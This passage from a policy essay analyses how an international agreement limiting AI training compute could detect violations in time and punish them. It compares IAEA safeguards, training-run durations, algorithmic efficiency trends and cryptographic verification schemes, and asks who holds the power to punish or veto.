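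It was reasonable to make Iraq explain, since it had the records and witnesses and had deceived earlier inspectors. But an honest government could also fail to prove that it had destroyed something twelve years before. An operator that cannot account for its chips might lose the right to buy more until it can. That is a proportionate response to poor records, but bombing a suspected data centre would require evidence that it exists.

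### Automatic penalties and human judgement

If every failed check triggered a penalty, no government could protect an ally by disputing the evidence. But at a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, slightly more than half of those punished in the earlier example would be honest. At 1 per cent, the system would punish more than ten honest facilities for every cheat. Rivals could also get a competitor punished by making its proofs fail.

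Human decision-makers can also act before evidence is confirmed. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Officials cited a soil sample containing a chemical used to make nerve gas. Tucker notes that no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result and nobody had tested comparison samples to rule out contamination.

A better test is whether acting now is worth the risk of a mistake. Let p be the chance of cheating, H the harm that a pause would prevent if the operator is cheating, and C the cost of pausing an honest facility. A pause is worthwhile if pH > (1 − p)C. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing a site with 20,000 chips costs about $29 million for a month or $2.9 million for three days. If the chance of cheating is 9 per cent, H must exceed about $300 million to justify the month's pause and about $30 million to justify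 the three-day pause.

Short, reversible pauses can therefore be automatic even when the evidence is too weak for a penalty. The earlier steps could also be automatic, so that if an operator missed a deadline, the next step would follow unless members voted to stop it. Final penalties should usually wait until people have examined the cause, except where the evidence proves the offence by itself, as two conflicting signatures can.

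A patient cheat could still exploit this caution by spreading one large violation across many small, ambiguous failures. Baker and colleagues suggest that enforcers could respond with a partial penalty, or with a full penalty in randomly chosen cases. Random full penalties would occasionally ruin an honest operator. A small fee for each unexplained failure would be easier to defend, because it would also give honest operators a reason to maintain their equipment, without accusing them of cheating.

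## Whether there is time to act after detection

Other parties can stop a violation only if they notice it and act before the violator finishes; otherwise, they can only punish it afterwards. Investigating a failed proof can take weeks, while a developer can finish some forbidden training runs in days.

### The nuclear agency's deadlines

Since the late 1970s, nuclear inspectors have planned around how quickly a state could make a bomb from diverted material. The IAEA starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon, assuming it has already built and tested everything else it needs.

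Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, set these times beside the agency's targets for detecting a diversion:

| Starting material | Time to make weapon parts | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
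| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran found the shortest conversion time realistic. By his estimate, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A state could therefore finish its parts three weeks before the one-month detection target expired. He also thought a month was too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the IAEA's staff to report to its Board and the Board to the Security Council. In practice, limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the targets required.

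Inspectors could not promise to stop a well-prepared state during the last step toward a nuclear weapon. Governments had more time to act because the earlier steps, such as building an enrichment plant, usually take years.

### How long a forbidden run takes

The draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues caps new training runs at 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. It rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, and the times below assume, as before, that chips reach 40 per cent of that speed.

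| H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 5 years | 6 months |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 10 months | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 42 minutes |

Sixteen H100s are the most anyone could keep together outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues set this limit low to make illegal training "infeasibly slow". That describes the five years needed for a new model, but not the six months needed for further training on an existing one. These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so a developer using them could reach either training limit in about half the time.

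Responses in earlier cases look slow by comparison. The next table gives the number of H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP before the response took effect, assuming that inspectors detect the run as soon as it starts.

| Response | Time taken | H100s needed to finish first |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to renew a one-day chip licence | Up to 1 day | 29,000 |
| Microsoft's suspension of Nayara | 4 days | 7,300 |
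| UN snapback, once triggered | 30 days | 970 |
| Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 | 7 weeks | 600 |
| First UN sanctions on Iran, after the finding | 15 months | 64 |

The cold store's 4,000 chips need about a week to finish the run. A daily licence would stop them in time, but these chips have no licensing hardware. A suspension as fast as Nayara's would also be in time if the chips were rented, but they are not. Every other response would come after the run had finished, even with perfect detection.

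Declared sites are much easier to deal with. Kimpson's current probe typically noticed hidden training within three seconds, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one place. Inspectors could stop a run within minutes if someone on site already had permission to cut the power. If inspectors first had to get permission from a council in another country, the fast sensor would save very little time.

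### Taking back a finished model

Inspectors who find 8 kilograms of stolen plutonium can weigh it, seal it and take it away. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might have about 100 billion weights, which at two bytes each would fill 200 gigabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. The owner could send copies to several countries before inspectors reached the building. Even if the inspectors seized every chip, they would not know whether they had recovered the model, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

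Stopping a training run partway doesn't remove the problem, because the violator still has its last saved snapshot. If the run was 80 per cent complete, that snapshot is a usable model, though probably somewhat weaker than the one the violator wanted. Weapons production is different, because half-finished parts are less useful to a government that has lost its workshop.

Even after a violator has trained a model, a penalty can reduce what it gains. Running a large model for millions of users, or using thousands of copies for research, takes many chips, which other governments or companies may be able to withhold. But inspectors would then have to police the use of models as well as their training. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous model because controls on use would be more invasive.

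A copied model remains useful after the violation ends, so slow detection is more damaging here than in the repeated game described earlier, where a cheat gained only until the others noticed. Under a pause, the copy could also keep its value for longer, because compliant members are not building anything better.

The prospect of later punishment might still deter the violator. Company directors who expect to go to prison may decide against the run even if the model would survive their arrest. The threat is weaker against a government that expects the finished model to help it defeat sanctions or an attack. For such a government, finishing the run would both secure the gain G and reduce the penalty F that anyone could impose.

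### Where detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how enforcement changes as dangerous training needs fewer chips. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. For each task, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of compute below which a policy stops working.

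If dangerous training came to need fewer chips, inspectors would lose the ability to find hidden chips before they lost the ability to monitor known ones or track new ones. They can monitor a known chip whether it belongs to a group of ten or ten thousand, although monitoring more owners costs more. They can also track new chips from the handful of factories that make them. A secret factory for advanced chips is impractical today. If simpler chips became good enough for dangerous training, a secret factory might become feasible, but it would still be easier to find than the small data centres that could use its chips.

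Satellites may miss sites below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Cooling towers reveal larger sites, but only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have them. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public images, and Koopmanschap and Barten stress that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check one by one. The same source estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 100 kilowatts. Millions of ordinary businesses have electricity demand of that size.

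Given these limits and the run times above, inspectors would have the least time to respond to the sites they are most likely to find. A site that satellites can probably find needs only three days to reach 10^24 FLOP. A site with 100 chips needs ten months, which would leave plenty of time to respond, but it fits in a shipping container and may never be noticed.

### Fewer chips and more possible violators

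Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues assume the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, and warn that inspectors would have to monitor clusters one-third as large each year to prevent developers from reaching the same capability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a newer, faster estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. They combined results from 38 tests into one scale of capability and used families of models built with the same methods to estimate how much capability extra computation adds. They attributed the remaining improvement over time to better algorithms.

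The range is from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain. Only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data. Two implied fourfold and fivefold gains, and the third implied a twentyfold gain, which Ho and colleagues themselves distrust. A government should plan for the requirement to fall quickly, but it cannot reliably predict when a particular limit will become too high.

Suppose 1,000 H100s can train a model with some dangerous capability in a month today. If training efficiency triples every year, about 110 would be enough after two years. If it grows sixfold every year, 28 would be enough after two years, and the number would drop below the draft's 16-chip limit early in the third year. To keep the same capability out of reach at the sixfold rate, members would have to cut the 10^24 cap to about 3 × 10^22 after two years, close to the level at which the draft now starts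 requiring approval. Universities, medium-sized companies and anyone who kept a few dozen old chips could then become violators.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. The cap of 10^27 FLOP in some other proposals would have allowed those models, which used less than a tenth of that compute.

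Further training of an existing model can also add a lot of capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well at predicting text after their first stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, which illustrates how much the later stage, reinforcement learning, can contribute. A violator that already has a good model may therefore need only this later stage, to which the draft's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies. The cold store could reach that limit in less than 18 hours.

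Small violators may not benefit from every improvement. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one method makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test for this effect. If the effect is strong, the number of possible violators will grow more slowly than a sixfold yearly gain implies.

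### Acting before the run starts

If a violation can be completed before anyone can respond, enforcement has to start beforehand. The MIRI draft requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. To get it, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. A thousand H100s could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in seven hours, so inspectors who reviewed it the next day would be too late to stop it.

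Punishing a developer requires evidence that it broke a rule, but either inspector can stop a training run that needs permission by refusing to sign, even if the developer has done nothing wrong. Washington and Beijing would thus have power over every medium-sized training run covered by the agreement, including those in countries with no seat on its council. They would use this power every week, whereas they might use sanctions once in ten years.

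Two other provisions in the draft save time in a similar way. Under the first, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of banned research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the council approves it for longer. Under the second, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This would spare members months of argument about motives, but a careless university laboratory would face the same presumption as a secret military project.

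The less time a government would have to respond to a violation, the more reason it has to act before one occurs. The draft allows Protective Actions when a violation is imminent, so a government might attack a building because it contained chips and had a new power line. Waiting for proof of training would give it better evidence, but the owner might have copied the model by then. The short pauses described earlier would do less harm, but they require access to the chips or their power supply.

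Somebody must hold each of these powers before anyone cheats. A treaty's thirty members could vote on a penalty over several months, but they could hardly do so for an alarm that needs an immediate response. They could limit an inspector's discretion by agreeing in advance on the response the inspector would carry out, but they would still have to trust whoever wrote the instructions and could change them.

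Members could also slow violations down instead of speeding up their response. If they scattered their chips in groups too small and too poorly connected for a large run, a violator would first have to bring the chips together, which would give others longer to decide. Scher and colleagues discuss an extreme version, dismantling the existing chips and the factories that supply them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They rejected this option to preserve the safe use of existing models. Keeping the chips means that someone must be ready to act quickly if they are misused.

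In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI laboratories voluntarily adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objected to relying on Pachocki's suggested measure of text prediction, partly because companies could respond by doing more reinforcement learning. He preferred to combine several measures of capability and risk, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories. Neither plan gives a government a new veto, and an evaluator who sees a company break its promise cannot stop the training run.

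### How much warning a large project gives

The three-day figure for 10,000 chips, like the IAEA's conversion time, assumes everything else is ready. A violator starting from nothing has to buy the chips, find a building with enough power, recruit engineers, collect data and run smaller experiments. Each step takes time and could expose the project. If inspectors notice the building work, they may have months to act before training starts. They would have less warning if the violator already ran a large legal data centre and only had to change what its chips were doing.

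The most dangerous models may still require very large training runs. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered most Claude models but not necessarily the strongest. He guessed that one of the strongest had needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a developer using the latest methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take two years on the cold store's 4,000 chips, or nearly ten months on 10,000 chips.

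Nesov's estimate is one commenter's guess, but it shows how much depends on the amount of compute needed to build a dangerous AI. If that amount is 10^26 FLOP, a hidden project must either be big enough for satellites to find or run for years. Inspectors would have a good chance of catching it, and even a slow council might have time to respond. If it is 10^24 FLOP, inspectors probably wouldn't have a good chance of catching the project, and a slow council probably wouldn't have time to respond.

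The extra time would also shrink as algorithms improved. If their efficiency rose sixfold each year, the ten-month run on 10,000 chips would take about eight days after two years. If it rose threefold, the run would take about a month. An agreement could slow this by banning research into better algorithms, as the MIRI draft does. Members would then have to monitor researchers as well as chips, through interviews, informants and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so monitoring them may be feasible, but it would give governments another power over people who had broken no rule.

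Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows that the time a country needs to catch up in secret can shrink during a pause even if algorithms do not improve. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that agree to pause AI development. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because it had been learning much of what it knew from the leader, and there is little new to learn from a leader that has paused. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months.

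The time left for a response is this catch-up time minus any delay in acting. As it shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter a secret project. In Gan's example, once they have less than 6.89 months to respond, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. That happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

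These figures come from an invented scenario and Gan does not present them as forecasts, but they show how much a slow decision could matter. If the countries took three and a half months to act, as long as it took to restore UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, they would have eight and a half months to spare at the start of the pause, but just over two months to spare two years into it.

Gan applies the test to Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is much longer than any of the limits in his example. Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter in backslashN's thread concluded from Anthropic's figures that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that the pause therefore could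 not last as long. Stopping the growth in chips during the pause would remove the cause of the shrinking window in Gan's model, but countries would give up computing power they could use for medicine, business and safety research.

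## Whether privacy-preserving checks change who can punish

An inspector and a cryptographic proof can both establish whether a data centre followed a rule, but different parties hold the evidence in each case. A government that can check a proof itself has less need to trust a rival's inspectors, and it gets less information that it could misuse. The checks also depend on keys and software, and whoever controls these may be able to use them to punish others.

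### The same stages under both methods

To enforce a training cap at a declared data centre, members need access to the site, information about what its chips did, a judgement on whether this activity broke the rule and, if it did, a penalty. The table shows who controls each stage.

| Stage | Ordinary inspection | Privacy-preserving checks |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The host government admits inspectors or refuses them | The host government still decides, and chip makers may also have to cooperate |
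| Information | Inspectors see the site and report to governments | The operator keeps its secrets, and the verifier gets a result |
| Judgement | A board or council | Software accepts or rejects a proof, and governments decide what a rejection means |
| Penalty | States, suppliers and courts | The same, plus whoever holds the keys if the chips can lock |

Privacy-preserving checks still need some ordinary inspection. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to work intensively at a site while they confirm what hardware it contains, then return for random visits, challenge inspections and changes of equipment. A government that turns away ordinary inspectors can turn these away too.

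Privacy-preserving checks mainly change who holds the information. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would learn more than the other members. If the checks revealed only whether each site had complied, there would be much less information to share unequally.

Judgement changes less, because people still have to decide whether a failure was caused by an expired key or a hidden training run. Software has an even smaller role under some rules, such as bans on research that would advance AI or weaken verification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers such bans, and its example of a verification authority is a technical body staffed by certain member countries. The other members would have to accept that body's judgement.

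### Proofs for everyone and proofs for one verifier

In an interactive zero-knowledge proof, the verifier sends random challenges and the prover answers them. A recording of the exchange convinces nobody else, because the two could have agreed on the challenges beforehand. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed how the prover could generate the challenges itself. It calculates each one as a hash of what it has already committed to, so it cannot pick a convenient challenge, and anyone can repeat the calculation later. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies this method to AI. Its system proves small pieces of a model's computation separately and merges the proofs into a single short one.

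With most digital evidence, the reader has to trust the computers that produced it. Harack and colleagues note that some cryptographic proofs are an exception, because the reader has to trust only the computer that checks them. A small country could therefore use its own computer to check a proof from an American data centre.

Cryptographers can also make a proof that convinces only one chosen verifier. The prover shows that either its claim is true or it knows the verifier's secret key. The verifier knows its key is safe, so it believes the claim. Everyone else has to allow that the verifier may have made the proof itself. If Beijing sent Washington such a proof, Washington could not use it to persuade Delhi that the claim was true.

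Most of the tools for checking AI training also leave outsiders relying on somebody's word:

| Method | Who can check the result | Whom everyone else has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public zero-knowledge proof | Anyone | Whoever confirms that the proof covers the real model and chips |
| Attestation | Anyone with the maker's public key | The chip maker, and whoever guards the chip |
| Recorded network traffic | The verifier, after the operator explains the traffic | The verifier |
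| Replay on a neutral cluster | The parties that control the cluster | Those parties |
| Current probe | The verifier that installed it | The verifier |

A compute cap depends mainly on the last four methods. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how developers could combine proofs of every training step into one certificate for a whole run, but it suggests starting with fine-tuning, because only a small add-on to the model changes. Public proofs of inference are closer to use, although *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold them. It judged the overhead far too high for commercial use with frontier models, though FlashProve's lower overhead makes random spot checks affordable. Proofs that would let every member reach its own finding are therefore least developed for compute caps, the rule that an AI treaty would most need to enforce.

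Governments may also prefer private checks because these let them settle doubts quietly, as Cold War delegates could. A failed public check would alert every rival and voter at once. Harack and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a state commits to its records immediately but reveals them later, and the delay shrinks as the parties gain confidence.

### What wider access to the evidence could change

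Suppose every declared site has to publish a valid proof by the first of the month. If one misses the deadline, all thirty treaty members know the next day without waiting for anyone's report. A violator's ally could still argue about the cause, but it could not suppress the fact or accuse the inspectors of incompetence, as Russia did over Syria. Members that had hesitated to punish because they distrusted the inspectors would lose that reason, but members with no stake in the dispute would be as reluctant as before.

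Inspectors would also have fewer opportunities to spy. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An inspector who receives only a yes or no from each site could not do the same. But a well-chosen question can still reveal a secret. Harack and colleagues imagine a verifier testing whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which would expose a weakness on the battlefield. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million. The operator therefore needs to see the tests, or have a neutral party check them, and be able to refuse any it objects to. But an operator that sees the tests too early can prepare a model that passes them.

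A narrow finding such as "this site exceeded its cap in November" also gives a government less of a pretext, because it is hard to present as evidence of a secret weapons programme. The old Iraqi chemicals that inspectors listed as "unaccounted for" were much easier to exaggerate. A missing proof is similarly vague, so a hostile government could still treat one caused by a server crash as a sign of something worse.

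More states might join an agreement if joining exposed fewer secrets. Each new member could punish a violator by restricting trade if the rules let members act individually, but could veto punishment if the rules required unanimity.

### What stays in the same hands

New members would have few chips to withhold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 per cent, with all other countries sharing the remaining tenth. Thirty governments might verify the same violation, but only a few could impose a serious penalty by cutting off computing power, and the ability to use force remains at least as concentrated.

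Those few could also choose whom to punish. Suppose the proofs reveal twenty similar violations in a year, ten by allies of the main chip-exporting country and ten by its rivals. The exporter restricts sales in response to eight of the rivals' violations and one of the allies'. All nine punishments are for real violations, but the choice of which to punish favours allies. Better detection would give the exporter more violations to choose from.

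Public proofs would at least expose this pattern, because everyone could count the violations that went unpunished. If only the exporter could check the proofs, it could publicise its rivals' failures and say nothing about its friends'. Selective punishment could therefore be easier to hide under private checks than under an international inspectorate that reports to all its members. Members could reduce the problem by agreeing on penalties in advance and requiring a public explanation for each exemption, though a powerful state could ignore both rules.

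### Keys, firmware and licence servers

Baker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor usually approves a chip's firmware, although it may be possible to transfer that authority to a verifier. Whoever approves the firmware decides what the chip measures and reports. If the hardware can also enforce rules, they could use an update to block some uses of the chip. Even if it can't, a vendor could withdraw the certificate that vouches for the chip's key. The chip would keep working, but its reports would fail verification, and an innocent owner would appear to have broken the rule.

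Public proofs can also depend on a secret. Some proof systems start from random numbers that their creators must destroy, because anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. Designers usually divide the work of generating these numbers among many people, so that the system is safe if at least one of them is honest. The parties to an AI treaty would have to decide who takes part.

A state could also hide a weakness in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending everything through two security processors, one built by each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly weaken the checks alone. But a bloc able to make its processor produce a wrong output on command could lock its rival's chips.

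With operating licences, the power depends on where the licence server is and who runs it. Harack and colleagues compare three options:

- **The operator's side runs it.** The verifier can watch each licence being issued, but a state can leave the agreement and keep its chips running.
- **The verifier runs it.** Leaving becomes costly, and the verifier gains some arbitrary power over the operator's chips.
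- **Several parties share it.** No party can issue a licence alone. If every key holder has to sign, an attacker that destroys one key can stop all future licences.

Backup keys would protect against that attack, but each backup could itself be stolen. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that faulty security circuits could block legitimate use, and that outsiders can trust the system only after investigating its design, its manufacture and how the keys get into the chips.

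The location of the chips gives governments another way to enforce an agreement. A state that leaves an agreement can seize computing equipment on its own territory, but it would probably lose any it had placed in a neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues therefore see such centres as a way for rivals to make their promises more believable. A centre used only for verification would give its host little power, especially if several countries hosted such centres.

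### Does verification alone add a power to restrict?

Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement based only on verification would give governments no additional direct power to restrict anyone. The chips' owner would know what each proof revealed and could refuse to provide it, and the chips would keep running. They are right about equipment that can only report, such as the current probe in Kimpson's experiment, which could detect training but not stop it.

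The freedom to refuse a proof is worth less if refusing brings a penalty. Aarne and Petrie themselves expect other states to retaliate through other channels against a state that stops providing proofs. If access to new chips depended on a proof, whoever chose the required proofs could restrict an owner by demanding one that the owner could not safely give. Verification would then make existing powers easier to use, even without adding an off-switch.

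Governments may also find it hard to adopt verification without adding controls over chips and training. Aarne and Petrie suggest denying operating licences to chips that a state reports missing, which closes a gap in the checks by adding a way to disable hardware. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, four of eight detailed proposals for AI agreements include cryptographic proofs of training, and three of those four also include kill switches, chip licences or prior approval of training runs.

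Baker and colleagues take the danger of concentrated power more seriously and propose safeguards against it. They would verify only the use of thousands of chips for several months, which would leave small users alone. Fewer users would be exempt if better algorithms made smaller clusters dangerous and governments lowered the limit. They would also have both sides examine network taps and sensors, which could otherwise contain hidden tools for spying or sabotage.

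Their proposal that several parties approve enforcement would restrain anyone who controlled an off-switch in the new hardware. But it would not restrain a country that used older and larger powers, such as refusing to sell chips or bombing a data centre.

Baker and colleagues also describe a licensing system in which a few of the operator's own chips would issue the licences. The verifier would monitor all communication with these chips and see every licence, but it could not refuse one. They suggest keeping spare issuing chips in secure places, since an attack on the issuing chips could still cut off the supply of licences. The system would help reveal undeclared chips, but the verifier could not use it to shut chips down, so any penalty would have to come from elsewhere.

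### The five arrangements compared

The table applies the two questions about centralisation to the arrangements described earlier. It assumes a treaty with thirty members and, for self-enforcing chips, five approvers.

| Arrangement | Who can punish alone | Who can block punishment alone | What public proofs would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few powerful states, as in MIRI's draft | Two or three, if the violator has nuclear weapons | The United States and China for Council penalties, nobody for Protective Actions | Other members could better judge whether an attack was justified |
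| Certain but mild penalties for companies | The company's own government, and others where it does business | Its own government, for penalties at home | Voters and other states could see which violations it ignored |
| Cloud providers and chip makers | Any supplier for a partial cut-off, often only the US government for a wider one | The US government for many suppliers, and sometimes the customer's government | Suppliers could act on the same evidence |
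| Chips that enforce the rules | Nobody, since it takes five approvers, or three under majority rule | Each of the five, or nobody under majority rule | Very little, because the key holders decide |
| Members punishing one another | Any of the other 29 in law, a few in practice | Nobody, unless a tribunal has to rule first | Members could act without waiting for a shared inspectorate |

Replacing inspectors with proofs would leave most of the second and third columns unchanged. Only self-enforcing chips create new punishers and new vetoes, and who gets these powers depends on who holds the keys. Petrie and colleagues add that a ruleset would be hard to use against one owner because it would generally be the same for everyone, whereas a licence can target a particular device.

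Public proofs would help most when members punish one another, because each member already has the right to act and may only need a finding it trusts. Small countries would still be deterred by the harm they would suffer from acting, as Ecuador was when it chose not to retaliate against the EU.

### Keeping the checker and the punisher apart

Checking and punishing are most separate when sites publish their proofs, the monitoring equipment can only report, and members impose penalties through trade. A neutral technical body can also keep them separate if it names violators but has no say over the penalty. One party holds both powers when a verifier runs the licence server, or when the company that signs a chip's firmware also decides who may buy more chips. MIRI's draft combines them by letting American and Chinese inspectors refuse a training run in advance. Separation makes it harder for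 a punisher to manufacture evidence, but a government may still refuse to punish an ally.

Courts can limit the choices of a punisher under their authority. A judge could use a proof to confirm what a developer did without seeing its model weights, and could order a supplier to restore a service it had wrongly withdrawn. No comparable court could reliably overrule the US or Chinese government.

An appeal needs a rule for what happens while it is pending. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing a site with 20,000 chips for ten days would cost an innocent operator $9.6 million. If the chips kept running, a guilty operator could perform nearly seven times 10^24 FLOP in those ten days. If inspectors could confirm that the remaining chips were doing something else, it would be safer to pause only the disputed work and require a ruling within days.

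Expiry dates determine who benefits from a deadlock. If members cannot agree on renewal, an expiring chip licence stops the owner from using the chips, while an expiring penalty releases the accused. The UN sanctions on Iraq had no end date, so one permanent member of the Security Council could keep them in place by vetoing their removal. An AI agreement could make penalties lapse after six months unless a majority renewed them, so that one powerful member could not prolong them alone.

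Under a shared veto, at least two members would have to vote against a decision to block it. The investigation into Syria's chemical attacks would then have continued after October 2017, when Russia voted against extending it and China abstained. The sanctions proposed that February would still have failed, because both countries voted against them. The United States and China might accept a shared veto for inspections, but each would find it much harder to give up the power to protect itself from punishment.
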